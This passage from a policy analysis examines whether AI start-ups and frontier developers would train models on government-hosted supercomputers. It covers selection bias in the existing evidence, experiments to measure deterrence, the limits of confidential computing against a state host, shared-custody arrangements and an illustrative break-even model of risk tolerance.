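These companies show that start-ups will train models on state-owned machines if the price is low enough. But under the rules of the 2024 competition, winners were to release their models for non-commercial use or publish their findings. Tilde later published the weights of the model it trained on LUMI. A company that plans to give its weights away has little reason to care whether the host copies them first, so Tilde's choice is no evidence of how a rival would act if its weights were its whole product.

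### AI companies that let governments in

Some companies with very valuable models have chosen to work closely with governments. In December 2025, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Collaboration Agreements with 24 Organizations* listed those that had signed memorandums of understanding under the Genesis Mission. They included Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and younger companies such as Periodic Labs and Radical AI, which use AI to discover new materials.

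This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a memorandum of understanding usually records intentions and creates few binding duties. Most of the large AI companies on the list are also supplying DOE with a service, not training their models at its laboratories. Anthropic promised its Claude models and a team of engineers to build tools for the laboratories, according to EnergyNow (2025). Google DeepMind promised scientists at all 17 national laboratories early access to its AI tools, beginning with one that runs on Google Cloud, as PYMNTS's *24 Companies Join US Genesis Mission to Harness AI for Science* reports. Scientists using that tool send questions to Google's computers, where the model's weights remain.

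OpenAI has gone further. When it signed its memorandum, it said it had already deployed frontier models at the national laboratories. In January 2025 it had announced one of these deployments, on Venado, a supercomputer at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Running a model there requires a copy of its weights, so OpenAI was willing to put a closed and very valuable model on a government computer.

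The deployment of an OpenAI model at Los Alamos is probably the best single piece of evidence against the idea that developers will refuse to trust a state host. But OpenAI had trained the model elsewhere, and running it at Los Alamos didn't require the training data or code. OpenAI could also expect to replace the model within months. A start-up training its only model at a state facility would expose the model, data and code together, and it couldn't negotiate with the laboratory as OpenAI could.

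**Government testers** usually don't receive a model's weights. In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to let a US government institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their major new models before and after release. Britain's AI Security Institute does similar work. The testers mostly send questions to a model on the developer's servers. Sometimes the developer gives them confidential documents about how the safeguards work, or access to a version with fewer safeguards. They can learn a model's weaknesses, but they can't run a copy themselves.

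Anthropic and OpenAI already sell almost anyone access to query their models, so they give up little by letting officials do so a few weeks before release. They also benefit if the testers find a dangerous flaw before the public does. A company could accept such tests and still refuse to train its next model on a government machine.

Whether a company could have refused also matters. At a summit in Britain in November 2023, leading developers agreed that governments should be able to test their models. The following April, Politico reported that several of them hadn't given the British institute access to their models before release. They faced no legal penalty, so the access developers did give in 2024 was fairly voluntary.

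Anthropic had much less choice in June 2026, when it promised the US government earlier access to its models during the export-control dispute. The American testing institute is part of the Commerce Department, which had imposed the controls. A developer in that position may agree to tests only to get its products back.

| Arrangement | What the government gets | Could the company refuse? |
|---|---|---|
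| **Genesis memorandums** | Use of the companies' models and help from their engineers. The announcements don't mention handing over weights. | Yes, at the cost of some business and goodwill |
| **OpenAI's model on Venado** | A copy of the weights on a government machine | Yes. OpenAI had many other customers. |
| **Testing before release, 2024** | The ability to question a model, sometimes with fewer safeguards | Yes. Some developers delayed without penalty. |
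| **Anthropic's promises, June 2026** | Earlier access to future models, and computing power for government research | Only with difficulty, while the export controls were in force |

### The firms that never applied

This evidence comes mainly from companies that dealt with the government in some way. DOE's 24 signatories had either answered its request for expressions of interest or already had projects with it, so the list couldn't include a firm that had decided to avoid working with the department. Of the firms that answered Decker and Sheinbaum, 87 per cent had already earned federal research money. The evidence therefore suffers from selection bias, since firms that chose to appear in these records may differ from those that didn't in the attitude toward government that the researcher wants to measure.

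Surveying only a facility's tenants can greatly understate how many firms stay away out of fear. Suppose 300 start-ups would use a state facility if they were certain that nobody would look at their files, but fear keeps 120 of them away. The other 180 apply, and 100 get computing time. The facility surveys those 100 and finds that three are worried about government access. Officials then announce that 3 per cent of start-ups have concerns, although fear deterred 40 per cent of the original 300.

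Most start-ups have never needed a supercomputer, and many that do need one don't know they can apply, so it would be just as misleading to assume that fear deterred every firm that never applied. If there were 5,000 AI start-ups in this example, the 120 deterred firms would be only about 2.5 per cent of those that never applied. The researcher has to find the firms that needed computing, could have used the facility and knew about it, and then ask why they went elsewhere.

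GAO's 12 companies came closest to this because GAO looked for firms that did little defence work. *Defense Acquisition Research Journal #109* recommends surveying contractors that stayed and studying how to attract new ones. To measure how much state hosting deters AI developers, researchers would also need a list that the government hadn't compiled, such as every AI start-up that raised money in the past three years.

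### How to measure deterrence

Asking founders directly whether they would be afraid to use a government computer would produce unreliable answers. Many would say yes because they give up nothing by saying so, much as European firms told pollsters after the Snowden leaks that they might abandon American clouds. In a **choice experiment**, each founder picks one offer from each of several pairs of computing offers, so avoiding a government host can mean accepting a higher price or a longer wait. The researcher randomly varies the price, waiting time, chip type, site owner, whether staff may open files, and the host's rights in the model.

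Because the features vary independently, the researcher can estimate the discount founders would need to accept each one. Suppose founders would want a 10 per cent discount to accept a state owner on the same terms as a private cloud, and another 25 percentage points off if staff could inspect their files. Most of the resistance would then come from the inspection clause, which the facility could rewrite, rather than from distrust of the government itself.

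The invitation shouldn't mention government access, or the most worried founders would be the most likely to reply. The sample should include enough foreign-owned firms to analyse separately, and the researcher should record where each firm runs its models now, because that affects how much control it would give up.

These choices would still be hypothetical. A **field experiment** would measure what firms actually do. A new facility could invite 1,400 eligible start-ups to apply for computing time and randomly assign each to one of two offers. One would have the standard terms, and the other would add a binding promise that staff won't open a tenant's files without telling the tenant. Both invitations should describe the rules on file access at similar length, so that neither group thinks about the subject more than the other.

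If 10 per cent of the first group applied and 15 per cent of the second, the standard terms would have deterred about a third of the firms that would have applied with the promise. With 700 firms in each group, the experiment would have roughly an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference. If the true figures were 10 and 13 per cent, it would need about 1,800 firms in each group, and a small country might not have that many AI start-ups.

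The result would be a minimum estimate, because founders who don't believe the promise would stay away in either group. The researchers could look for these founders by phoning a random sample of firms that didn't apply and asking why before suggesting any reasons, though some would probably say they never opened the letter.

EuroHPC JU would be well placed to run such an experiment. Its Playground track is quick enough that long waits wouldn't distort the results. It also takes an interest in what its users want, and its *Publications* page lists a June 2026 study of what academic, public and industrial users need from supercomputers.

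The facility should also record what applicants plan to upload. The promise might attract no extra applicants but persuade twice as many to bring a proprietary model instead of an open one. In that case, counting applications would not reveal that the standard terms had deterred firms from bringing their most valuable work.

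## Can encryption and secure hardware keep the host out?

A founder who doesn't believe a facility's promise not to read their files might still trust technology that makes the files unreadable to the host. Ordinary encryption can't keep them unreadable once training starts. Recent chips can hide a running job from the machine's operator, but they protect a tenant much better against a curious administrator than against a government that has the servers in its own building.

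### Where the host can read a training job

Suppose the twelve-person enzyme company encrypts its data, code and base model, keeps the key, and uploads the files to a state facility. When the job starts, a server's main processor (CPU) loads the files into memory and passes them in batches to the GPUs, the AI chips that do the training. The GPUs keep the weights in their own memory and constantly exchange updates with one another. The job also occasionally saves a checkpoint, a copy of the unfinished model, so a crash won't waste the whole run.

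The table compares ordinary encryption with confidential computing, in which the chips themselves keep data from the machine's operator.

| Where the data are | Can the host read them with ordinary encryption? | Can it with confidential computing, if the chips work as designed? |
|---|---|---|
| **On the way to the facility** | No | No |
| **On the facility's disks** | Not until the job starts | No |
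| **In CPU memory** | Yes | No |
| **In GPU memory** | Yes | No |
| **On the links between chips in a server** | Yes | No, on the newest GPUs |
| **On the network between servers** | Yes | No, if the tenant's software encrypts the traffic |
| **In checkpoints** | Yes, with a key taken from memory | No, if the job encrypts them before saving |

Cloud companies have long let customers hold their own encryption keys, which works well for backups that nobody needs to open. But a server can't train on encrypted files, so the tenant must send it either the key or the decrypted data. The host's operating system controls the server's memory, and an administrator can copy whatever is there. Anyone who copies the key can also open the files on the disks, even if the tenant later refuses to send the key again.

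### How confidential computing works

Confidential computing narrows down what the tenant has to trust. It still relies on the CPU, the GPUs, the manufacturers' built-in software (firmware) and the programs it chooses to run. It no longer has to rely on the facility's administrators, operating system, disks or cables. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, describe the version that Nvidia builds into its AI chips. A job would go roughly like this:

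1. The facility starts a confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off software computer inside the server. The CPU encrypts its memory with a key that the host's software never has, so an administrator who copies the memory gets scrambled data.
2. The GPU starts in confidential mode. It blocks outside access to the tenant's data and agrees on a temporary key with the virtual machine, which they use to encrypt everything that passes between them.
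3. The CPU and GPU produce signed reports of the hardware, firmware and software that are running. This step is called attestation. The GPU signs with a secret key that Nvidia builds into it at the factory.
4. The tenant's computer at home, or a checking service the tenant trusts, verifies the signatures and compares the reports with a list of approved versions.
5. If everything matches, the tenant's computer sends the key for its files directly into the virtual machine. If the facility has loaded altered software, the check fails and the key stays at home.
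6. The job decrypts the files inside the protected area and starts training. It encrypts each checkpoint before writing it to the facility's disks.

The tenant still has to know that the approved software is safe. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a 2026 forum post by an engineer at the blockchain company Ritual, discusses this problem. On Google's cloud, for example, a customer can confirm that the firmware is the version Google published, but can't rebuild it from source code to see what it does. A state facility that supplied its own start-up software could hide a backdoor in it. A tenant should therefore ask for software that outsiders can inspect and rebuild.

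The protection also makes it harder to get help. Each server normally has a separate chip that gives technicians full remote access for repairs. In confidential mode, Nvidia's GPUs show them little more than whether the card is healthy, and turn off the counters that engineers use to find out why a job is slow. This would stop a support engineer from learning a start-up's methods, but small companies often want help from a public facility's engineers.

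Few existing public supercomputers could offer all this. Nvidia's confidential mode needs an Intel or AMD CPU with matching features. Frontier and LUMI can't use it because they have AMD GPUs, and JUPITER, Europe's most powerful supercomputer, is ruled out by its Arm-based CPU. Supercomputer jobs also usually run directly on the host's operating system, so there is no virtual machine to seal off.

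The host would have to change its rules as well as its machines, because staff couldn't carry out the file inspections that the Department of Energy's terms allow if only the tenant had the encryption key.

### What it costs in speed

Running a finished model confidentially slows it only a little. Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports a throughput loss of about 1 to 8 per cent on the company's B300 chips. Training slows more because the GPUs have to keep combining their updates, and each GPU has to encrypt what it sends and decrypt what it receives.

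*Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that training on secure hardware took 8.7 times as long on average across six models, and about 42 times as long for GPT-2-XL, a small language model from 2019. Under the usual method, each time *n* GPUs combine a batch of updates, they perform 4 × (*n* − 1) encryption and authentication operations. GPT-2-XL combines updates 142 times in every training step, so four GPUs need 4 × 3 × 142 = 1,704 operations per step. When the updates were sent in fewer, larger bundles, GPT-2-XL took three times as long to train instead of 42.

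Those figures are a poor guide to current chips. Nvidia hadn't released the software for joining several H100 chips in one confidential machine, so Lee and colleagues imitated it with their own encryption code. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can themselves encrypt the links between up to eight GPUs.

In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured the slowdown on an actual server with eight B200 chips. Both work for a company called Confidential.ai. A training step for a model with 41 billion parameters (the individual numbers in its weights) took 15.8 seconds with protection and 13.95 without, a slowdown of 13 per cent. A mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token, slowed by 11 per cent. The slowdown was 24 per cent with a less precise number format called FP8, because the arithmetic is faster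 and communication therefore takes up a larger share of each step.

A tenant could accept a 13 per cent slowdown. If a state facility charged a quarter less per chip-hour than a private cloud, the protected job would still cost about 15 per cent less than an unprotected one in the private cloud.

The eight-GPU limit is more of a problem. At the speed Asad and Grunseid measured, eight chips could fine-tune the 41-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens in about 16 hours. Training it from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule of thumb, would take nearly a year and a half. The battery company that fine-tunes a model could use confidential computing today, but a company training a large language model from scratch would need many servers working together.

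**Sending data between servers** is slower in confidential mode. A GPU can normally send data straight to a GPU in another server. Nvidia's confidential mode blocks this on the system Asad and Grunseid tested, so the data must pass through both servers' CPUs. The encrypted path between a CPU and a GPU carried only about 10 gigabytes a second, while GPUs in the same server combined updates at 156 gigabytes a second with encryption on.

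Asad and Grunseid didn't measure training across servers, but a rough calculation gives an idea of the delay it would add. Updates for the 41-billion-parameter model come to about 82 gigabytes, or 10 per GPU in an eight-GPU server. To combine them across many servers, each GPU would send and receive about 20 gigabytes. At 10 gigabytes a second, that takes about four seconds, which would add a quarter to a 16-second step if none of it overlapped with the computing. With larger batches, the delay would be a smaller share of each step, but a poorly tuned job could slow down much more.

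Newer hardware should ease this limit. Nertney and Gilson (2026), both of Nvidia, told an industry conference in June how the company is extending attestation to its Vera Rubin racks, which join 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. Nvidia says the racks are in full production. Even if each GPU were only as fast as a B200, 72 of them would cut the training time from a year and a half to about two months.

Nertney and Gilson also listed remaining problems, including inconsistent implementations and the difficulty of proving that dozens of separate chips belong to one trusted system. No published measurement of confidential training on a Vera Rubin rack appears to exist, and the largest models need many racks.

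### Against a government that has the servers

In 2025 researchers published several attacks on confidential computing that require physical access to the server. The Ritual engineer describes two of them, WireTap and TEE.fail, which needed only about $1,000 of equipment. Together they affected recent Intel and AMD server processors. For Intel processors, the researchers obtained the secret keys that sign attestation reports. A host with such a key could forge a clean report, and the tenant's computer would then send its decryption key to an unprotected machine. SecurityWeek reported that TEE.fail also broke attestation for Nvidia's GPUs, because that attestation depends on the CPU.

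The manufacturers mostly answered that they had never promised to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats the company's position that they are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company doesn't plan to provide mitigations, the same answer it gave about a different physical attack in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing*. AMD did release updates in December 2025 for another flaw that needed physical access, described in *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, although it considered that flaw out of scope too. Nvidia aims to resist "basic" physical attacks but excludes sophisticated ones.

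This position is reasonable for an ordinary cloud. Amazon guards its data centres, so an outsider would struggle to reach a server. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) argues that a real fix would require new memory-encryption hardware, which isn't realistic for now, and that tenants should meanwhile check who owns the machine. Sakurai proposes that the owner sign a certificate for each CPU's unique number. The tenant can then confirm that its job is running in, say, Google's guarded building and not in an attacker's workshop. Intel is developing a similar scheme.

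At a state facility, such a certificate proves that the machine belongs to the state, which is the party the tenant fears. Sakurai's design explicitly assumes that the owner can be trusted with physical access. The certificate would still be of some use if an independent operator ran the facility, because an intelligence agency couldn't secretly swap in its own machine.

A state host also has more time to tamper with the hardware than a thief in a commercial data centre, who has to get past the guards, work quickly and leave unnoticed. The state employs the guards, and its technicians can take a server away for a week under the pretext of maintenance. This advantage shrinks once the job ends, because the chips use temporary keys and destroy them when the virtual machine shuts down. To get the weights, the host would have to act while the job is running or obtain the key to the tenant's encrypted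 files.

Some attacks don't require physical access. According to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*, a 2026 study found that a malicious host could use software alone to read and alter protected memory on AMD servers and forge attestation reports. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted a root secret from an older generation of AMD chips, also with software. Manufacturers can usually patch such flaws, and a tenant can refuse to run on unpatched machines. But an attacker who has already copied a root secret still has it after the patch, so a tenant would be wise to avoid old chips.

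**Influence over suppliers** could give a government another way in. The Ritual engineer argues that Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root secrets of the chips they sell, and that a government could order them to hand these over. The engineer admits that this is speculative, and also suggests that a US national security letter would be enough. Those letters cover only basic customer records, however, so officials would need a broader order.

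If this kind of pressure works, it matters which country hosts the tenant's servers. Intel, AMD and Nvidia are American companies, so at Oak Ridge the US government controls the servers and also has jurisdiction over the chip makers. At a Finnish gigafactory, Finland would control the servers but would need US help to put pressure on the chip makers. That separation may not protect the Dutch company described earlier, because the 2025 attacks worked without any help from the manufacturers.

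Confidential computing can still make access much harder for the host. Under the Department of Energy's login terms, an administrator can copy a model with one command. With confidential computing, officials would need a specialist and an unpatched flaw, and several people would probably know about the operation, any of whom might talk. Dionna Glaze, who worked on the technology at Google, describes its purpose as "making compelled disclosure of customer data technically too expensive". This protection would probably be enough for the enzyme company, but a developer whose model could find flaws in military software should assume that a determined host could read the model.

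### Guarding the machines

A tenant that can't rely on the chips to keep the host out could control physical access to them. Commercial data centres already rent out locked cages in which customers install their own servers. A state facility could likewise supply the building, power and cooling while the tenant owned the machines and posted its own guards. The host's administrators would have no accounts on the tenant's servers, and the department's login notice probably wouldn't apply to those servers.

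Estonia does something similar with its national records. Under a 2017 agreement, it keeps copies on its own servers in a Luxembourg government data centre, and Luxembourg has promised to treat the space much like an embassy. A company would need a special law or treaty to get the same immunity. Without one, police with a warrant could still open the cage holding its servers, but they would struggle to do so without the company finding out.

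Most start-ups couldn't afford this. A server with eight B200 chips costs several hundred thousand dollars, and one guard post staffed day and night takes about five people, nearly half as many as the enzyme company employs. A start-up that came for the host's cheap chips would have to buy its own. A large AI company might accept those costs to get a hardened building and help against foreign spies. But if the site followed the draft SL5 standard's rules on clearances and escorts, the host might still decide who could serve as a guard.

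Shared custody would be cheaper. The tenant and the host could each hold one of two keys to a rack. They could also put numbered seals on the servers and both receive the video from a camera pointed at the door. A government could still break the seals, but doing so would leave evidence.

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, thinks hardware that a state can't tamper with is unrealistic. To check whether countries keep agreements on AI chips, Ansari recommends making tampering visible, as international nuclear inspectors do. Those inspectors put seals and cameras in plants that the inspected government owns and guards, so their position is close to that of an AI developer renting compute in a state facility.

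Seals and cameras can't stop an administrator from logging in remotely, so shared custody works best when combined with confidential computing. The confidential-computing chips would keep administrators out, and the seals would show whether anyone had tampered with the chips. A contract with fixed damages for a broken seal would give the host a reason not to break one.

Repairs would be a nuisance because the two sides would have to open the rack together. When Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B on 16,000 chips, unexpected faults interrupted the job 419 times in 54 days. At that rate, a tenant with 72 chips would have about one interruption a month, and could fix many of them without touching the hardware. A large developer would need a representative on site all the time.

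The arrangement also needs long leases. Someone could tamper with a server before a tenant's three-week allocation began, and a seal applied on the first day wouldn't reveal it. A facility with many short-term users could instead give the second key to an independent custodian, who would watch the racks for every tenant from the day the racks arrived. No public computing facility appears to offer this to AI developers yet.

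### Computing without decrypting

In principle, **fully homomorphic encryption** would let a tenant use a host's chips without giving the host readable data. The chips add and multiply encrypted numbers and produce an encrypted answer that only the tenant can decrypt. Even with complete control of the machine, the host would learn nothing about the data from the computation.

The method is far too slow for training large models. Each number becomes part of a large mathematical object, so every multiplication involves much more data. Each operation also adds a little random noise, and the computer must regularly run a slow clean-up step before the noise ruins the answer. Researchers usually report slowdowns of thousands of times or more. Even a thousandfold slowdown would turn a one-month training run into one lasting 83 years.

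**Multi-party computation** splits the data between several operators. In a simplified version, the number 7 might become 19 at one facility and −12 at another. Neither facility can work out the original alone. Each can do additions by itself, but they have to exchange messages to multiply, and training consists mostly of multiplication. The Ritual engineer warns that this makes computation much slower and adds a great deal of network traffic. A developer would also need two hosts that wouldn't share their halves with each other, so two agencies of the same government wouldn't be safe.

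Both methods are more practical for small calculations, such as running a modest model on a few hospital records. A developer could use them for the most sensitive part of a project and train the rest normally.

### What the host can still do

The next table shows how far each measure would restrain each of the five powers a host might have.

| Host's power | Own keys for stored files | Confidential computing | Tenant's own guarded machines | Shared custody | Computing on encrypted data |
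|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Read or copy** | Only until the job starts | Stops ordinary administrators, perhaps not a determined state | Stops anything short of forced entry or hacking | Exposes physical tampering, but doesn't stop remote access | Fully, but too slow for large models |
| **Disclose to others** | Host can pass on only encrypted files until the job starts | Same limits as for reading | Same limits as for reading | Same limits as for reading | Host can pass on only encrypted files |
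| **Claim use rights** | No effect on the contract | No effect | No effect | No effect | No effect |
| **Cut off access or block removal** | No | No | No, since the host controls the power, network and exits | No | No |
| **Influence research** | No | No | Slightly, since the host doesn't allocate machine time | No | No |

Encryption doesn't protect a company whose contract requires it to deliver a working model, because the company has to hand over weights that the government can use. If the company only rents machines, a government right to use its files is worth much less, because the host can't read them.

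The host can **cut off** a tenant without access to its data, and Nertney and Mandakolathur acknowledge that no software can prevent this. The tenant then loses whatever the job has done since its last checkpoint, but the host gets no readable data. NERSC's rule gives the government unlimited rights in data left behind after a sudden termination, but the government couldn't read a company's checkpoints if the company had encrypted them and kept the key.

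Encryption could make it harder for a tenant to get its own model out of a hardened site. Security staff would want to inspect outgoing files in case a spy was smuggling out another tenant's weights, and they can't inspect an encrypted checkpoint. The tenant might have to either let them see the decrypted model or leave it at the site.

A government can still serve a legal order directly on the tenant, and a tenant that has the key can't claim it is unable to comply. But the tenant would at least learn of the demand, whereas an order to the host might have stayed secret.

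Even with encryption and secure hardware, the host will know from its ordinary records **who is training, when and at what scale**. According to Ansari, software has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten kinds of model, using signs such as power use and network traffic, though nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their work. A state facility would seldom need such software, since tenants describe their projects when they apply. If a start-up finished a long training run and immediately asked for machines to serve customers, the host could guess, without reading any files, that a product launch was near.

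## Which developers would stay away, and what would change their minds?

Neither contracts nor secure chips can rule out government access, so a developer has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for cheap computing and better security. A simple model can help show which developers would be most cautious. Its numbers are illustrative, but they can be roughly checked against market prices.

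### A decision rule

The model compares a state facility with renting privately, over the useful life of one AI model.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| **G** | Saving on computing |
| **V** | The part of the model's value that depends on secrecy |
| **S** | Reduction in the expected loss from theft |
| **R** | Cost of the host's restrictions, such as delays and limits on who can log in |
| **L** | Share of V that the developer loses if the state misuses its access |
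| **d** | Additional exposure, meaning the extra chance of such misuse |

To avoid counting the same risk twice, S covers theft by criminals and foreign spies, and d covers only misuse by the host state. The developer accepts the offer if

*G + S > R + d × L × V*

The highest exposure it would tolerate is therefore

*break-even d = (G + S − R) ÷ (L × V)*

Suppose that misuse by the state would cost a developer half of V, that theft would cost the same, and that state hosting cuts the chance of theft by 2 percentage points. S is then 1 per cent of V. The table applies the rule to a domestic start-up, a "frontier challenger" trying to catch up with the leading AI companies, and a foreign-owned start-up.

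| | Start-up | Frontier challenger | Foreign-owned start-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| **V** | $50m | $5bn | $50m |
| **G** | $5m | $50m | $5m |
| **S** | $0.5m | $50m | $0.5m |
| **R** | $1m | $80m | $8m |
| **Break-even d** | 18% | 0.8% | Declines even at zero |

The start-up gains $4.5 million from the move and would lose $25 million if the state misused its access, so it would accept any added risk of misuse below 18 per cent. The challenger has a hundred times as much to lose but saves only ten times as much on computing. If state hosting added one percentage point of risk, the start-up would still move but the challenger would not.

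Because theft and misuse cost the same here, a 2-point cut in the risk of theft offsets a 2-point rise in the risk of misuse. The start-up's saving on computing, after restrictions, adds another 16 points to its tolerance. The challenger's restrictions cost more than it saves on computing, so its tolerance falls from 2 per cent to 0.8. A company with far more to lose and the same G and R would decide almost entirely on whether the site reduced the risk of theft by more than it increased the risk from the host.

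The foreign-owned start-up would refuse state-hosted compute even if it trusted the host completely, because the restrictions outweigh the benefits. Researchers would be wrong to count it among the firms that fear government access.

### Are these numbers realistic?

**The saving on computing** is easiest to check. The usual yardstick is the rental price of Nvidia's H100, a chip from 2022. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October the price was $2.74 an hour on an index of actual transactions, while the median advertised price was $3.53. At $2.74, the start-up's $5 million would rent about 208 chips for a year, or 1.8 million GPU-hours.

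Most public allocations are much smaller. The EU's Fast Lane, described in LUMI's *EuroHPC JU access calls for AI Factories*, provides up to 50,000 GPU-hours, worth about $137,000 at the same price. Suppose the start-up uses this to fine-tune its $50 million model on an ordinary supercomputer that protects it no better against theft, and spends $50,000 on adapting its code. It gains $87,000 but puts $25 million at risk, so it should be more cautious than the challenger and refuse if the additional exposure is above about 0.35 per cent. It would do better to use a small allocation for experiments that don't involve its valuable files.

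A few start-ups have received allocations close to the size assumed in the model. Split equally among the winners, the computing in the EU's 2024 competition came to 2 million GPU-hours each, which would cost about $5.5 million on H100s. The winners used machines with older, slower chips, so they probably saved a good deal less than that. The competition's publication rules also excluded any company that wanted to keep both its AI model and its findings secret.

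The saving also depends on where the start-up would otherwise rent. IntuitionLabs' *H100 Rental Prices Compared* (2025), updated this October, lists prices from $1.49 to $6.98 an hour, with Amazon's reserved blocks at $5.97. For the same 1.8 million hours, a start-up leaving Amazon would save $10.9 million and tolerate an exposure of 42 per cent, while one leaving the cheapest provider would save $2.7 million and tolerate 9 per cent.

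Prices have also changed a lot in the past year. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reports that the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026. Chips without a contract were sold out from February to April, according to the firm's *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*. A start-up that can't find chips at any price would value a public allocation at more than the market rate. But by late November sellers had unsold servers and rental rates were falling, according to The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates*. If that continues, public computing will be worth less to everyone.

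V can also change with the market. Phillips (2026) reports in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* that the price of using AI models plunged this year while renting chips became more expensive. Both changes should make a state facility more attractive. Higher chip rents mean a developer saves more by using the facility, and lower prices for using models mean the developer has a less profitable model to protect.

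**The challenger's $50 million saving** is small for a company of its size. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said in October that a gigawatt of AI computing brings in $40 billion a year, or $40 million per megawatt. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that customers pay about that much on three-to-six-month contracts, but only $9.7 million to $18.7 million on five-year contracts. A challenger renting 100 megawatts at the five-year price would pay roughly $1 billion to $1.9 billion a year, so $50 million is a discount of 3 to 5 per cent. A 20 per cent discount on a $1 billion bill would raise its tolerance from 0.8 to 6.8 per cent.

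Governments may not want to give large companies such discounts. A state host could instead offer short leases at long-lease prices. Each megawatt would then save the challenger at least $21 million a year compared with a short private contract, so three megawatts would be enough to save $50 million.

**The reduction in theft** is mostly a guess, because nobody can yet measure how well SL5, the highest security level, works. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, described a task force of around 40 people that aims to give American AI labs the option of SL5 within three years. There also appears to be no public estimate of what SL5 would cost a single developer.

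A hardened building would also solve only part of the problem. IFP lists software and people among the areas that need work, and notes that a leading lab may have up to billions of lines of code. A tenant would bring its own code and staff, including any flaws in the code and any spies among the staff. If hosting cut the chance of theft by only 0.2 points, the challenger would decline outright, but the start-up would still tolerate about 16 per cent.

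Some developers would otherwise pay for strong security themselves, and the money they save belongs in G. If the challenger had planned to spend $200 million protecting its own site equally well, it would tolerate nearly 7 per cent even if S were zero.

The $80 million figure for **the cost of restrictions** is plausible and, if anything, low. If the challenger's model earns its $5 billion evenly over two years, each week of delay costs about $48 million, so $80 million covers a total of about 12 days. A training team could easily lose that much time to a hardened site's escorts and file inspections. RAND expects operating restrictions to limit the uses of even its simpler design, which is for running finished models.

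A week's delay costs the start-up about $0.5 million, so its $1 million covers two weeks of delay. Even with no additional exposure, it would turn down the computing if it had to wait more than about 11 weeks. The slower EuroHPC routes can take much longer.

### Varying the assumptions

Each row of this table changes one assumption and leaves the others alone.

| Change | Start-up | Frontier challenger | Foreign-owned start-up |
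|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 18% | 0.8% | Declines |
| **Half the saving on computing** | 8% | Declines | Declines |
| **Twice the saving** | 38% | 2.8% | 10% |
| **No reduction in theft** | 16% | Declines | Declines |
| **Twice the reduction in theft** | 20% | 2.8% | Declines |
| **Half the cost of restrictions** | 20% | 2.4% | 6% |
| **Misuse costs all of V** | 9% | 0.4% | Declines |
| **Misuse costs a tenth of V** | 90% | 4% | Declines |

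The start-up's decision is fairly robust. An exposure of 8 per cent, its lowest figure in the table, would mean that one in twelve such tenants suffered harm from state hosting that they would have avoided elsewhere. That seems unlikely in a country with independent courts, at least for a company whose model has no military use.

It would become more cautious as it grew. If its model came to be worth $500 million while its allocation stayed the same, its tolerance would fall from 18 to 3.6 per cent. A facility might therefore attract many young companies but lose the most successful ones.

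Whether the challenger would use state-hosted compute depends on almost every assumption. This is a problem for the proposals for hardened sites, because a foreign intelligence agency would spend heavily to steal a model like the challenger's. The small companies most willing to use the sites are less likely to need that protection.

### Three other kinds of developer

**An open-weight developer** publishes its weights, so it has few secrets for the host to misuse. It may still want to protect its training data, its methods and a few months' lead. If those are worth $2 million, misuse would cost it $1 million, but it would gain about $4 million from using the facility, so it should accept even if it is certain officials will read everything.

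But many companies publish some models and keep their best one closed. They can decide where to train each model separately, so a company might train an open model at the state facility and keep its main product elsewhere.

**A company whose main customer is the host government** risks losing that customer, because a ministry that could copy the model might stop paying for it. If misuse would cost the company 90 per cent of V instead of half, its tolerance would fall from 18 to 10 per cent. But the ministry may already hold a copy under an existing contract, in which case hosting adds little exposure. A ministry that wants updates also needs its supplier to stay in business.

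Such a company may not feel free to refuse. If turning down the facility would cost it $3 million in government orders, accepting is worth $3 million more and its tolerance rises to nearly 17 per cent. Its use of the facility would be poor evidence that companies with other customers would accept the same terms.

**A company whose investors or customers object** bears a cost as soon as it signs, whether or not anybody opens its files. Suppose the start-up's founders aren't worried, but a potential investor dislikes the login notice and values the company at $5 million less. The restrictions now cost the company $6 million, more than the $5.5 million it would gain, so it declines even at zero exposure. Losing a foreign customer worth $5 million in profit would have the same effect.

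A founder in this position needs something to show the investor's lawyers. A short standard contract that they have seen before might impress them more than better encryption. Some customers could even prefer state-hosted compute. An arms maker, for example, might want a supplier that trains its models in a guarded government building.

### What a host could change

Each of the safeguards in the earlier sections affects a different part of the calculation.

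| Change by the host | Term | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| **More free computing** | Raises G | Another $5m takes the start-up from 18% to 38% |
| **Better defences against theft** | Raises S | Each further point of theft prevented adds a point to a firm's tolerance |
| **Faster decisions, easier access for staff** | Lowers R | Halving R triples the challenger's tolerance to 2.4% |
| **Advance permission to send the model to a foreign parent** | Lowers R | If R falls from $8m to $2m, the foreign-owned start-up tolerates 14% |
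| **Fixed damages for misuse** | Lowers L | A $10m payment takes the start-up from 18% to 30% |
| **A legal ban on other uses, an independent operator, notices and logs** | Lowers d | The limit stays the same, but the real exposure is more likely to be below it |
| **Confidential computing** | Lowers d, but also G | Worth having if d falls enough to justify slower training |

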